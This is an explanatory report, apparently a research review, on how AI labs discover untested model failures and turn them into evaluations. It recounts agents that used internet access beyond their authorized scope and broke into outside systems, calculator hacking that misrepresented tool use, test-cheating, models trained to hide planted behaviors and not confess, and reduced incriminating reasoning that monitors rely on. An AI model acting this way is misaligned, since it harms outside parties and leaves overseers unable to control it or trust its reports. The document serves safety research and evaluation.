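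A separate model may still miss the problem if it reads the wrong material. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. But with the research model, the monitor would probably have missed the incident without the model's written reasoning about the harm.

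### How Anthropic searched its old transcripts

In its first review, Anthropic used an AI agent to search 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while collecting material for METR's ongoing independent investigation, and found the January incident among them.

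The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. At one minute each, a person would need more than 70 working years to review them. Claude reviewed them all and found the same four incidents and no others at least as severe.

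This is impressive, but the search began with a question that people had taken from another company's accident. The question was also narrow, so the first scan would have missed a model that lied about its work without leaving any trace of internet use.

Anthropic also revised its interpretation of the incidents the search found. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe their surroundings were simulated. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. It now sees two alignment problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to suit what it is already doing, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

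The change came from experiments in which researchers edited a transcript and let the model continue from that point. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it said so from about 11% to 88%. Yet it still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. It gave up its original route only when the researchers inserted an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet. For Opus 4.7, further evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of runs in which it engaged with the company's site from about 69% to 23%. A test that checks only whether a model stops at real systems would therefore misdescribe what went wrong with Opus 4.7.

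Another of these experiments supports OpenAI's worry about long tasks. A reminder of which systems were in scope made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time when it came right before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

### Tests built from the incidents

Anthropic had seen milder forms of both problems before and described them in system cards, so it doesn't regard them as a new kind of misalignment. But it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had mixed signs of being simulated or real and no solution within the permitted scope. The company had nearly the right behavior definitions, but its threat model left out the conditions that made the behavior severe.

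It has since added three scenarios to its pre-release testing, using an internal version of the software behind Petri. The first recreates the faulty capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

The second scenario tests the same problem in ordinary software and data work, using tasks that a model can't finish without crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the worst model here, but its chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The third scenario is a simplified version of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. No released Claude model carried out the attack, but a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs.

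These percentages are hard to interpret, partly because the auditor was trying to provoke misbehavior. Also, in every capture-the-flag run with severe harm, the model had written that its surroundings were fake in some way, which was true because they were simulated. In the original failure, models believed this when it was false. A test can't safely reproduce that failure, since it would need real victims.

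Another 12 scenarios measure biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and most earlier models back to the Claude 4 series scored between 4.5 and 6. The tendency had apparently existed for more than a year, but Anthropic had not tracked it closely until the incidents.

A more sensitive test might have changed Anthropic's decision about which version of Mythos 5 to release. Anthropic had trained one version on tasks meant to teach it boundaries, including impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. A second version, trained without these tasks, did slightly worse on the alignment evaluations of the time, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. As with GPT-4o, the clear preference of people using the model outweighed a vague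 warning. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left out the boundary training. On the new scale, a version trained with a broader set of such tasks averaged 2.8, against 4.1 for the released model.

### The cost of waiting for incidents

These cases support the view that choosing good tests does not require unusual foresight. People or models find failures in the logs, and each failure supplies a threat model with realistic details. The new tests can also cover situations beyond the original event, as the scenarios about ordinary software work do. A company can learn from another company's failure too. Anthropic would probably not have searched its transcripts in July without OpenAI's disclosure, and it built one of its tests directly from OpenAI's incident.

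The drawback of learning from failures is that they have to happen first. Here the damage was limited, but outsiders who had not agreed to any test bore some of it. Waiting for a first case isn't acceptable for the worst harms that evaluations are supposed to prevent, such as help with a biological weapon. Learning can also be slow, as seven months passed before anyone discovered the January incident.

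Test designers also can't learn from an incident until someone recognizes it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents broke into Hugging Face about two weeks later. Anthropic had a similar problem in training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated monitors' correct warnings about flawed tasks.

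Outsiders often lack the information to turn an incident into a test. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public incident databases usually omit sensitive material such as the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. Without that reasoning, it would have been hard to see that Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 failed for different reasons. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log agent incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

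Tests based on past incidents may also be too specific to those incidents. Mowshowitz argues that studying failures works if it leads developers to the underlying problem, but that patching one symptom after another leaves them "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble the Hugging Face incident. Before that incident, OpenAI monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in the evaluations where it began.

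Test designers could have learned some of these lessons without an incident by asking what a very persistent model would do with a task it couldn't solve. Earlier results showed that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in. Those tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the ones that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Anthropic's tests had the same weakness, since the intended machine was unreachable in several runs.

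Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that every exercise is solvable and that the environment is sealed. It also wants them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. Before an evaluation starts, the model under test should look for ways out of the environment, under close human supervision, and report any it finds. The model then does much of the checking, but people had to learn from an accident that the assumption of a sealed environment needed to be checked.

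## Searching real conversations for failures nobody listed

A company that runs a chatbot can learn how its models fail from its records of millions of ordinary conversations, some of which contain failures that nobody has reported. In 2026 OpenAI described two ways for models to search conversations for failures without a fixed list. One method looks for users who became unhappy and works out what the assistant did wrong. The other gives old conversations to an unreleased model and examines its replies. Together they are the strongest evidence so far that models can propose what to test.

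### Looking for users whose mood gets worse

When a chatbot lets people down, they tend to complain, repeat the question or sound more discouraged with each message. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used these reactions to find failures. Reasoning models, given no list of failures to look for, searched past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse. For each conversation they found, they judged whether the assistant had done something wrong that could explain the change, and quoted the evidence. Models then grouped the diagnoses to find recurring problems.

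In one conversation, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicenter was. ChatGPT relied on outdated sources and confidently described a weaker earthquake in a different place. The user questioned the answer several times, but ChatGPT repeated it and said there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the user's area. The judge recognized that the sources were wrong and that ChatGPT should have been less certain.

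In another, a user asked for an Excel macro that would delete certain data, which could have meant clearing some cells or removing whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. In the next message, the user reported that all the data was gone. A judge that saw only the request and the code could easily have missed the harm, because the code fit one reading of the request.

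Both failures break a general rule in OpenAI's Model Spec about taking uncertainty into account. A model writing tests from that rule might have thought of an ambiguous request to delete data, but it would have had to guess which of many possible ambiguities mattered. The conversation contained one that had already caused someone to lose their work.

Sheahan found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a Model Spec violation. These conversations are a good place to look first, but searching only those would miss most violations. Suppose mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and 2% of these contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 conversations, the search would cover 200 violations and miss 900.

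It would also miss some kinds of failure more often than others. A user the chatbot flatters may leave happier, as many did during the GPT-4o incident. Other failures harm someone who isn't in the conversation. One user had ChatGPT polish a message asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. In what Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", the judge noticed this only because the message mentioned distress, which looked like a sign that the user was upset.

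### Whether the judges are good enough

To test the judges, Sheahan used a set of real conversations and red-teaming examples, some harmless and some not. The test measured each judge with the F1 score,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of flagged conversations that really contain a problem and $R$ is the share of problem conversations that the judge flags. GPT-5 did better than OpenAI's older o3 model, which did better than o1. The judges also rated each problem's severity from 0 to 7, and the stronger models came closer to the ratings of human experts. Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, was not capable enough for this kind of audit. Since GPT-5 dates from August 2025, current models can probably do it better than any judge in the study.

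The test set contained more bad behavior than normal traffic does, so a good F1 score doesn't mean that most flags in real use will be right. Suppose a judge catches 80% of problems and wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations. If half of all conversations contain a problem, 94% of its flags are correct. If only 1% do, only 14% are correct. Grouping similar diagnoses helps because a problem diagnosed in hundreds of conversations is less likely to be a judge's mistake, but grouping helps least with rare failures.

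The groups also reproduced known differences between OpenAI's models. For instance, the judges found that GPT-5 had a less colloquial tone than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements, which matched users' complaints and OpenAI's release notes. This is good evidence that the judges can recognize real patterns without being told to look for them, but weaker evidence that they can find patterns nobody has noticed, because people already knew about these.

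### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

A search for unhappy users finds a failure only after it has affected them. Deployment simulation, which OpenAI described in June 2026, tries to find failures before release. In the version that Williams and colleagues tested, it has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
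2. The new model, called the candidate, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misalignment that nobody had seen before.
4. The researchers add any new types "of interest" to the list of known misbehaviors and fix a grading prompt for each type on the list. A model then uses these prompts to measure how often each type appears, and this rate is the forecast.
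5. If the company releases the candidate, the researchers apply the same grading prompts to its real conversations and check the forecast.

For example, a user planning a wedding might discuss venues with GPT-5 for six messages and then ask what 85 dinners at $64 each would cost. The researchers delete GPT-5's answer and have GPT-5.1 write a new one.

Bloom and Petri generate test situations from someone's idea of a failure, while here the situations come from real users who had no failure in mind. Adding more conversations covers more situations without anyone inventing them. The audit can find unlisted failures only if the judge's catch rate for them, the earlier $r$, is above zero.

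Replayed conversations also look much less like tests than conventional evaluations do. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each conventional evaluation in the comparison that way, usually because of their format. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test should therefore be less likely to recognize a replayed conversation as one.

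The method simulates only one reply. Williams and colleagues tried longer simulations in preliminary experiments, but these didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts. However, the older model wrote all the earlier replies in each conversation, so a failure that builds up over many of the candidate's own messages may be harder to see.

Agents pose another problem, because their next step depends on files, websites and programs that change. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has another model simulate the results of the agent's commands. It tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees, then showed a model pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked it to identify the real one. At first, the model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close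 to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past command results and read-only network services.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to work in the background.

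One category covers reinforcing a user's delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. GPT-5.4 did this in 5.2 of every 100,000 replies, compared with a forecast of 3.1. These rates are much lower than Bloom's for delusional sycophancy because they cover replies to all users, and few users express such beliefs.

The researchers compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. For disallowed content, a category's real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases in 13 cases. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

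Half of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. The models gave no unsafe answers to those prompts, so the test showed no change even when the real rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies. Without the three extremism cases, deployment simulation would score nine out of ten and Challenging Prompts seven. With smaller changes included, the scores were 20 and 16 out of 27. Deployment simulation did better in every comparison, but there were few cases.

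For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered three hypotheses in advance. They scored each forecast by how unsurprising it made the real result. If $K$ of $N$ sampled replies showed a behavior and the forecast rate was $p$, the score was

$$-\frac{K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)}{N},$$

with lower scores being better.

| Hypothesis for GPT-5.4 | Result | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The forecasts beat the assumption that GPT-5.2's rates would continue | Better in 11 of 20 categories but not on average ($p$-value 0.66) | None |
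| The forecasts beat estimates from Challenging Prompts | Better in 6 of 9 categories and on average ($p$-value 0.047) | Some, but not confirmatory |
| No new type of misalignment occurs in about 0.003% or more of ChatGPT traffic | The audit found none | Consistent, if the audit works as assumed |

Two categories show why the simulation did no better than the simplest assumption. GPT-5.2 had lied about its tools, for instance by inventing results, in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a rate of 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 207, so it would have given good warning of the increase. GPT-5.2 had fabricated facts in 268 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast that this rate would fall to 127 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 322. A company that sees only the forecasts can't tell which of them is wrong.

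The $p$-value for the comparison with Challenging Prompts changed as the researchers revised their work. It was 0.13 for the forecasts they registered on March 6. After GPT-5.4's release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, before they looked at the real results, and the $p$-value fell to 0.006. Afterward they found an error that had made the Challenging Prompts estimates look worse than they should, and correcting it raised the $p$-value to 0.047. Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory, because they made the final corrections after seeing the outcomes.

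### Calculator hacking

The best evidence that the audit can find an unlisted failure comes from GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking. Asked about the wedding dinners, the model might enter 85 × 64 into the browser and present this as a search. The answer of $5,440 would be correct, but the user would be misled about where it came from.

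OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classes this behavior as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what the score was supposed to encourage. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, write that GPT-5.1 had learned to use search superficially. This suggests that training gave some credit for opening the browser even when the model looked nothing up. A later name for the behavior, "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", suggests that the model may also have benefited because a calculation produces no web page to cite.

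Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT traffic from these releases. When they simulated GPT-5.1's release using conversations with GPT-5, the audit found it. But GPT-5.1 was already in use by then and the researchers knew about the behavior, so they say only that the audit "would have" surfaced it before release. Even if nothing in the audit hinted at the behavior, the researchers knew which result would count as a success.

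Calculator hacking was also fairly easy to find, because it was the most common of the misaligned behaviors tracked in GPT-5.1, so Williams and colleagues describe the result as limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity. Still, it is a real example of the step that Bloom leaves to people. Ordinary questions brought out the behavior, without anyone having to write a scenario about arithmetic or suspect the browser tool.

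Those questions didn't have to be recent. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. In the replays, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use. The older models' responses almost certainly didn't contain this failure, so searching the original chats would not have worked in place of replaying them.

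Once OpenAI knew about calculator hacking, it began tracking it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) included the behavior in an early trial of deployment simulation, which was mainly meant to check for sharp increases. OpenAI concluded that very significant increases in misaligned behavior were unlikely. In real use, calculator hacking and lying about tools both became more than three times as common as in GPT-5.2. Both were still rare, at about 0.04% and 0.2% of replies respectively, so people could reasonably disagree about whether these increases were very significant.

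Calculator hacking also produced the largest forecasting error. The April forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the behavior had become more common. The researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 to separate flaws in the simulation from changes in what users ask. They attribute most of the error to the simulation, probably because it generated replies with different software than ChatGPT uses. They have since fixed this, and estimate that with a perfectly realistic simulation the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

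An error like this could also make new failures harder to discover. At 1.7 cases per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain only three or four cases, compared with about 70 at the real rate. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, the audit might have had too few examples to identify it as a new type, even though it was common enough in real use.

### What people still decide

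Because the audit looks for types of misalignment, somebody has to define what counts as a type. In Williams and colleagues' registered plan, a discovery procedure proposes candidate types, and a separate adjudication step checks whether any existing category covers them. For each new type that passes, the researchers define a judge and count the cases in the full sample.

The rules for deciding whether a behavior fits an existing category can determine whether it is discovered as a new failure. One of the 20 categories, lying about tools, covers misstating or inventing a tool's output. A broad reading of that category might include calculator hacking, which would then only raise an existing score. Under a narrow reading, calculator hacking needs its own category. Neither reading is obviously wrong, but a separate category makes it much easier to see what changed in GPT-5.1 and trace the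 cause.

The finding that GPT-5.4 had no new type of misalignment also depends on two assumptions. The researchers assumed that the audit never misses a type with at least ten cases in the sample, and that there are at most ten new types. They then looked for the lowest rate $\theta$ at which

$$\Pr[\text{fewer than 10 cases in } N]\le\frac{0.05}{10}.$$

With $N$ at about 700,000, this gives 0.00286%, or roughly 20 expected cases. The calculation accounts for the chance that too few cases land in the sample, but it can't show that a judge would recognize ten cases in the sample. Calculator hacking is the only evidence on this point for a type of failure that was really new.

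When the audit finds a new type of behavior, the researchers add it to the taxonomy only if it is "of interest", and types left out get no forecast. They also chose to search only for misalignment. OpenAI notes that the same replays could measure any property of a model's behavior, so this limit came from the researchers' priorities, not from the method.

The user-reaction study also relied on human choices. People decided to investigate worsening user moods, and human experts supplied the severity labels for testing the judges. Models could plausibly take over some of this. A model might have suggested looking at users who abandon a task or return with the same question, and the stronger judges already came closer to the experts' view of severity. But a judge learns little about severity from mood alone, since a user may be furious about a formatting error and calm about dangerous medical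 advice.

A judge can also look for failures without a taxonomy or a signal from the user. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in published Petri results. The two methods ranked them almost identically (Spearman correlation of 0.97), even though Petri uses invented high-stakes scenarios and WildChat consists largely of short everyday chats.

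One explanation is that a model's everyday behavior reflects how it will behave in more serious situations. Another is that Petri's overall score depends heavily on ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right. Under either explanation, an OpenAI model with no list could rank models about as well as a tool that used long lists written by people. A ranking doesn't identify new failures, though. The judge also described each problem it found, but someone or something would have to sort those descriptions before using them to come up with a test.

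Several of these judgments also rely on the candidate's chain of thought. A reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicates that the statement is untrue. If a model stops writing such things down, its measured fabrication rate can fall even though it is just as dishonest. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehavior. Fewer visible clues might explain part of that drop, but probably not all of it, since Astra also did better in OpenAI's tests of whether models respect security boundaries.

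In the WildChat experiments, the average forecast for the misalignment categories was off by a factor of 2.5 when the judge could read the model's reasoning and 3.1 when it could not, and Williams and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. This is encouraging for outside researchers, who usually can't see a model's reasoning or a company's private conversations. But Sheahan and Carroll found that forecasts from WildChat were much worse for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, probably because people in 2023 and 2024 used chatbots for simpler tasks.

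### Failures too rare to appear

Even a judge that never makes a mistake can find only what is in the sample. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a probability of

$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}300{,}000}\approx 12\%$$

of appearing at least once in 1.3 million. The table gives the chances for more common failures as well, and includes the chance of ten cases because that is the number at which the researchers assumed the audit would always notice a new type.

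| Frequency of the failure | Expected cases in 1.3 million conversations | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 13 | over 99.9% | about 83% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.3 | about 73% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.13 | about 12% | almost 0 |

The 12% figure is too high for a failure that arises in only one model, because the 1.3 million conversations come from four releases. The chance of seeing the failure falls to about 7% in the 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4, and to 2% in the 200,000 from each of the others. It would take about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. OpenAI says its experiments are limited in practice to behaviors that occur at least once in 200,000 messages.

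A company can wait for complaints about a mild failure, such as a bad recipe, but not about help with a biological weapon. Such help may be rare only because few people ask for it. Suppose one conversation in ten million comes from somebody trying to grow a dangerous pathogen, and the model helps every time. Replaying 1.3 million random conversations would probably miss this, but one well-written test would reveal it, because its author knows which threat to test for and can put the model directly into that situation. Real conversations are an especially poor source here because somebody planning an attack has good reason to use a Temporary Chat or refuse to share data, and the study excluded both kinds of conversation.

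Williams and colleagues suggest making rare failures easier to find by sampling more heavily from conversations that are likely to produce them, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is about microbiology and all the failures occur in those conversations. The failure rate among them is then one in 10,000, so replaying 30,000 of them gives the same 95% chance of seeing at least one failure as replaying 30 million random conversations. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, the researchers would divide the rate they found in the microbiology conversations by 1,000. However, somebody must first suspect that conversations about microbiology are likely to produce failures.

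A model that has read about past attacks and laboratory methods may well suggest the right subject to test for, so a person doesn't have to do it. But the model would have to reason from its knowledge of the world, as people do when they write threat models, because the sampled conversations would probably contain no example to learn from.

Old conversations also leave a gap when models gain a new ability, no matter how many are collected. WildChat users could not ask GPT-3.5 to work alone for several days, so replaying their messages can't show what a newer model would do on the third day of such a task.

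## Experiments on whether models can propose the right hypothesis

Nobody has a complete list of the failures in ChatGPT's conversations, so OpenAI's researchers couldn't tell how many their audit had missed. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by using behaviors that researchers planted or whose cause they can check.

These experiments involve three tasks: finding a hidden behavior in a single model, describing what changed between two models, and explaining a behavior that someone has already noticed. The results for each task are worth keeping separate because a model that can explain an odd behavior may still be bad at finding one.

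### Finding a hidden behavior

Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviors for AuditBench and trained four models to have each one, making 56 models in total. The behaviors include deference to users, opposition to AI regulation, a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally.

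Half the models learned their behavior from 3,000 example conversations, mixed with ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 displayed the behavior. During an audit, the system prompt identifies every target as PRISM-4.

Many of the models admitted their behavior when questioned, which would have made the test too easy, so the researchers trained them not to confess, half with a weaker method and half with a stronger one. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the stronger method cut the confession rate of the document-trained models from about 51% to 2%.

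The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Its task was to find the planted behavior, and it could chat with the target and change the target's system prompt. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten candidate behaviors. An audit succeeded if another model judged that any of the ten matched the planted one. The researchers audited every target 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, including plain chat.

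| What the auditor had in addition to plain chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Bulk prompts: the target continues a raw text | 58.0% |
| Bulk prompts: the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Bulk prompts: the target continues an answer someone else began | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri's default seeds | 30.9% |
| A version of the target steered toward honesty | 22.3% |

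In the three best tools, a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time and collects the target's responses. The tool that has the target write the user's message exposed the favoritism toward Anthropic's researchers. The auditor rarely found this behavior through plain chat, because the target behaves normally until a user mentions working at Anthropic. But the target had learned from conversations with such users, so when it wrote a user's message, it often invented someone from Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the target treated people from different companies. The auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another.

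Each behavior accounts for about seven percentage points of the average success rate, so the rise from 35.5% to 58.0% is about the same as if the auditor had gone from never finding three of the behaviors to always finding them.

Most of the improvement came from the document-trained models. With the raw-text tool, the auditor succeeded in 86.6% of its audits of the ones with the weaker training against confession. A model trained on documents about PRISM-4's faults may well write another such document when given text to continue. An auditor wouldn't have this advantage with a fault that came from reward signals, like GPT-4o's sycophancy.

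The hardest targets had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The auditor found their behaviors in 22.2% of audits, averaged over the tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These figures probably understate what current models can do, since Haiku 4.5 was not a leading model even when the researchers used it. But the researchers developed the tools partly on 12 of the 56 models, which may have raised the tools' success rates.

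AuditBench can't show whether a model would think of a failure that people had missed, because people wrote the list of 14 behaviors. The auditor also knew that there was one planted behavior to find, whereas a real model may have several faults or none. The underlying model, Llama 3.3 70B, also has its own quirks, and an auditor that reported one of those instead of the planted behavior would get no credit, however serious the quirk was.

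### Evidence that the auditor didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools often produced evidence of the planted behavior, yet the auditor did no better with them than without them. They checked the evidence by showing the tools' results to a judge that knew the behavior and asking whether the results pointed to it.

One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into labeled features, detected features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditor responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, but never tested whether the model wrote the expected answers into its programs.

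Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the AuditBench auditor mistook it for sycophancy, a more familiar fault. Bloom had little trouble measuring similar enthusiasm with most auditors, because it was given a description of the behavior.

The auditor also underused some tools. It never had the target continue a raw text in two thirds of the audits where it could. Other tools distracted it. When it had Petri's results, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did without them, and in half of these audits it tested ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behavior. With Petri, it found the deference to users more often (41 of 64 audits, up from 17) but the strong concern for animal welfare less often (37 of 64, down from 60).

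Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy, but coming up with the right one among so many possibilities is hard. The auditor did sometimes find the right one. For a model skeptical of AI regulation, it succeeded in one of 16 audits with plain chat and eight of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, whose features included AI governance and regulation. Those features were close to a description of the behavior, unlike the programming features, which indicated only the subject.

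People don't always find the answer either. In an earlier exercise, three of four human teams found the single planted objective. Their target and tools were different, so this gives little idea of how people would do on AuditBench.

### Wrong guesses

AuditBench gives full credit if one guess in ten is right and takes nothing off for the other nine. In a real audit, somebody has to follow up every guess. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how often auditors report behaviors that aren't there. If an auditor reports $R$ behaviors and $V$ of them are false, its false discovery rate is the average of

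$$\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}$$

over many audits.

Researchers at Google DeepMind gave auditors five topics, including when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English and when it draws cats of one color too often. An auditor might see three long French recipes for stews and report that the model always writes more about stews in French. The researchers then tested each reported pattern with 100 new queries. For methods that relied on the auditor's own judgment, including an agent modeled on the one in AuditBench, the false discovery rate (the average share of reported patterns that were false) ranged from about 40% to nearly 100%.

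Statistical testing can fix much of this. Madras and colleagues had auditors spend half of their queries on proposing patterns and the other half on testing them. The tests give each pattern an e-value, which works like the winnings from a bet. Someone who starts with $1 and bets that the pattern is real should not expect to come out ahead if it isn't, so large winnings are good evidence. If the auditor may propose up to $K$ patterns and the researchers want a false discovery rate of at most $\alpha$, they accept the $k$ strongest patterns, for the largest $k$ at which the weakest of them has an e-value of at least

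$$\frac{K}{\alpha k}.$$

With $K=50$ and $\alpha=0.1$, a pattern needs an e-value of at least 500 to be accepted alone, but if ten patterns pass together, each needs only 50.

This lowered the false discovery rate to around 0.1, but the auditors made 36% fewer true discoveries with the same number of queries. Part of the loss comes from having to fix $K$ in advance. An auditor that could have proposed 50 patterns but proposed only 20 faces a threshold 2.5 times as high as it needs to be. The researchers' own method, DISCO, uses the number of patterns the auditor actually tested, and it found more true patterns than comparable methods with the same guarantee.

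Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the purpose. A company that wants to publish a claim about a model should probably accept the loss. If it is looking for a rare and dangerous failure, it may prefer to keep the longer list and check it by hand. The researchers also chose the subjects for the auditors in this experiment, telling them to look into recipes and cats.

### Describing what changed between two models

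An auditor comparing two models has an easier job in one respect, because it can ignore whatever they share. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding what else changes when someone modifies a model for a particular purpose.

The method sorts a large collection of prompts into groups with similar content and has the two models being compared answer them. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis in plain language, such as "the new model hedges more when it gives medical advice." A second language model receives the hypothesis and one answer to a prompt outside that sample. Without being told which model wrote the answer, it scores from 0 to 100 which of the two the answer fits better.

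If the scores separate the two models better than chance, the hypothesis passes. Because the method tests many hypotheses, the researchers set the threshold so that, on average, at most 5% of those that pass should be false. They also report the AUC, which is the chance that a random answer from the new model scores as more typical of the new model than a random answer from the old one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

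Pope and colleagues tested the method by comparing a copy of a Gemini model instructed to adopt a persona with an ordinary copy. They ran this test four times for each of 36 personas. In all 144 runs, the method produced a correct description of the persona at least once, using only prompts about other subjects.

However, almost every hypothesis passed the test, though only 65% described the persona. The rest mostly described related but vaguer traits, and they still separated the models well, with an average AUC of 0.90. A hypothesis can therefore pass by helping to tell two models apart without naming what changed. The 5% error rate covers only whether the models differ in the way the score measures. Pope and colleagues point out that a passing hypothesis may still contain some wrong clauses.

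They then compared three real pairs of models. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs.

| What someone had done to the model | Prompts about personality and values (135 groups) | Unfinished texts about people and other subjects (50 groups) | Questions that invite common misconceptions (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained it on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
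| Changed ten facts in its weights | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Trained it to forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Changing the ten facts, one of which involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, produced the strangest result. The model often drifted into politics, especially that of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. When continuing a text about an entertainer, it routinely turned the person into a political figure. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard test that looks only at whether a model answers yes or no showed almost no change.

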